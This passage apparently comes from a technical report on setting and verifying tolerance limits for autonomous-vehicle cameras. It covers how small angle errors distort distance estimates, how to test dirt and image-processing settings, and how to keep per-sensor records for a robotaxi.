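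The other rows are harder. The range for the tone curve comes from the simulated detectors of Liu, Lian and colleagues, and a current detector may tolerate more. Even a seemingly strict limit of 0.25° on the vertical angle allows a car 50 metres away to be estimated at 44 or 59 metres, using the flat-road formula and a camera height of 1.5 metres. The edge-matching methods that Ma and Yan tested could not correct errors this small, so a vehicle might be unable to confirm that it meets its own limit.

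The 5 per cent limit on dirt has the least experimental support. A manufacturer could set its own limit by moving a patch of dirt step by step across test images. It could find the ranges for the ISP settings by varying one setting at a time, as Molloy and colleagues did. It would also have to test some settings together, because two changes within their separate ranges may do more harm in combination.

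Recording the state of each sensor would be manageable. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi would need 23 records, one for each camera, lidar and radar. Devices of the same type could share most of their entries, so mainly calibration, dirt and repairs would need to be tracked for each device.
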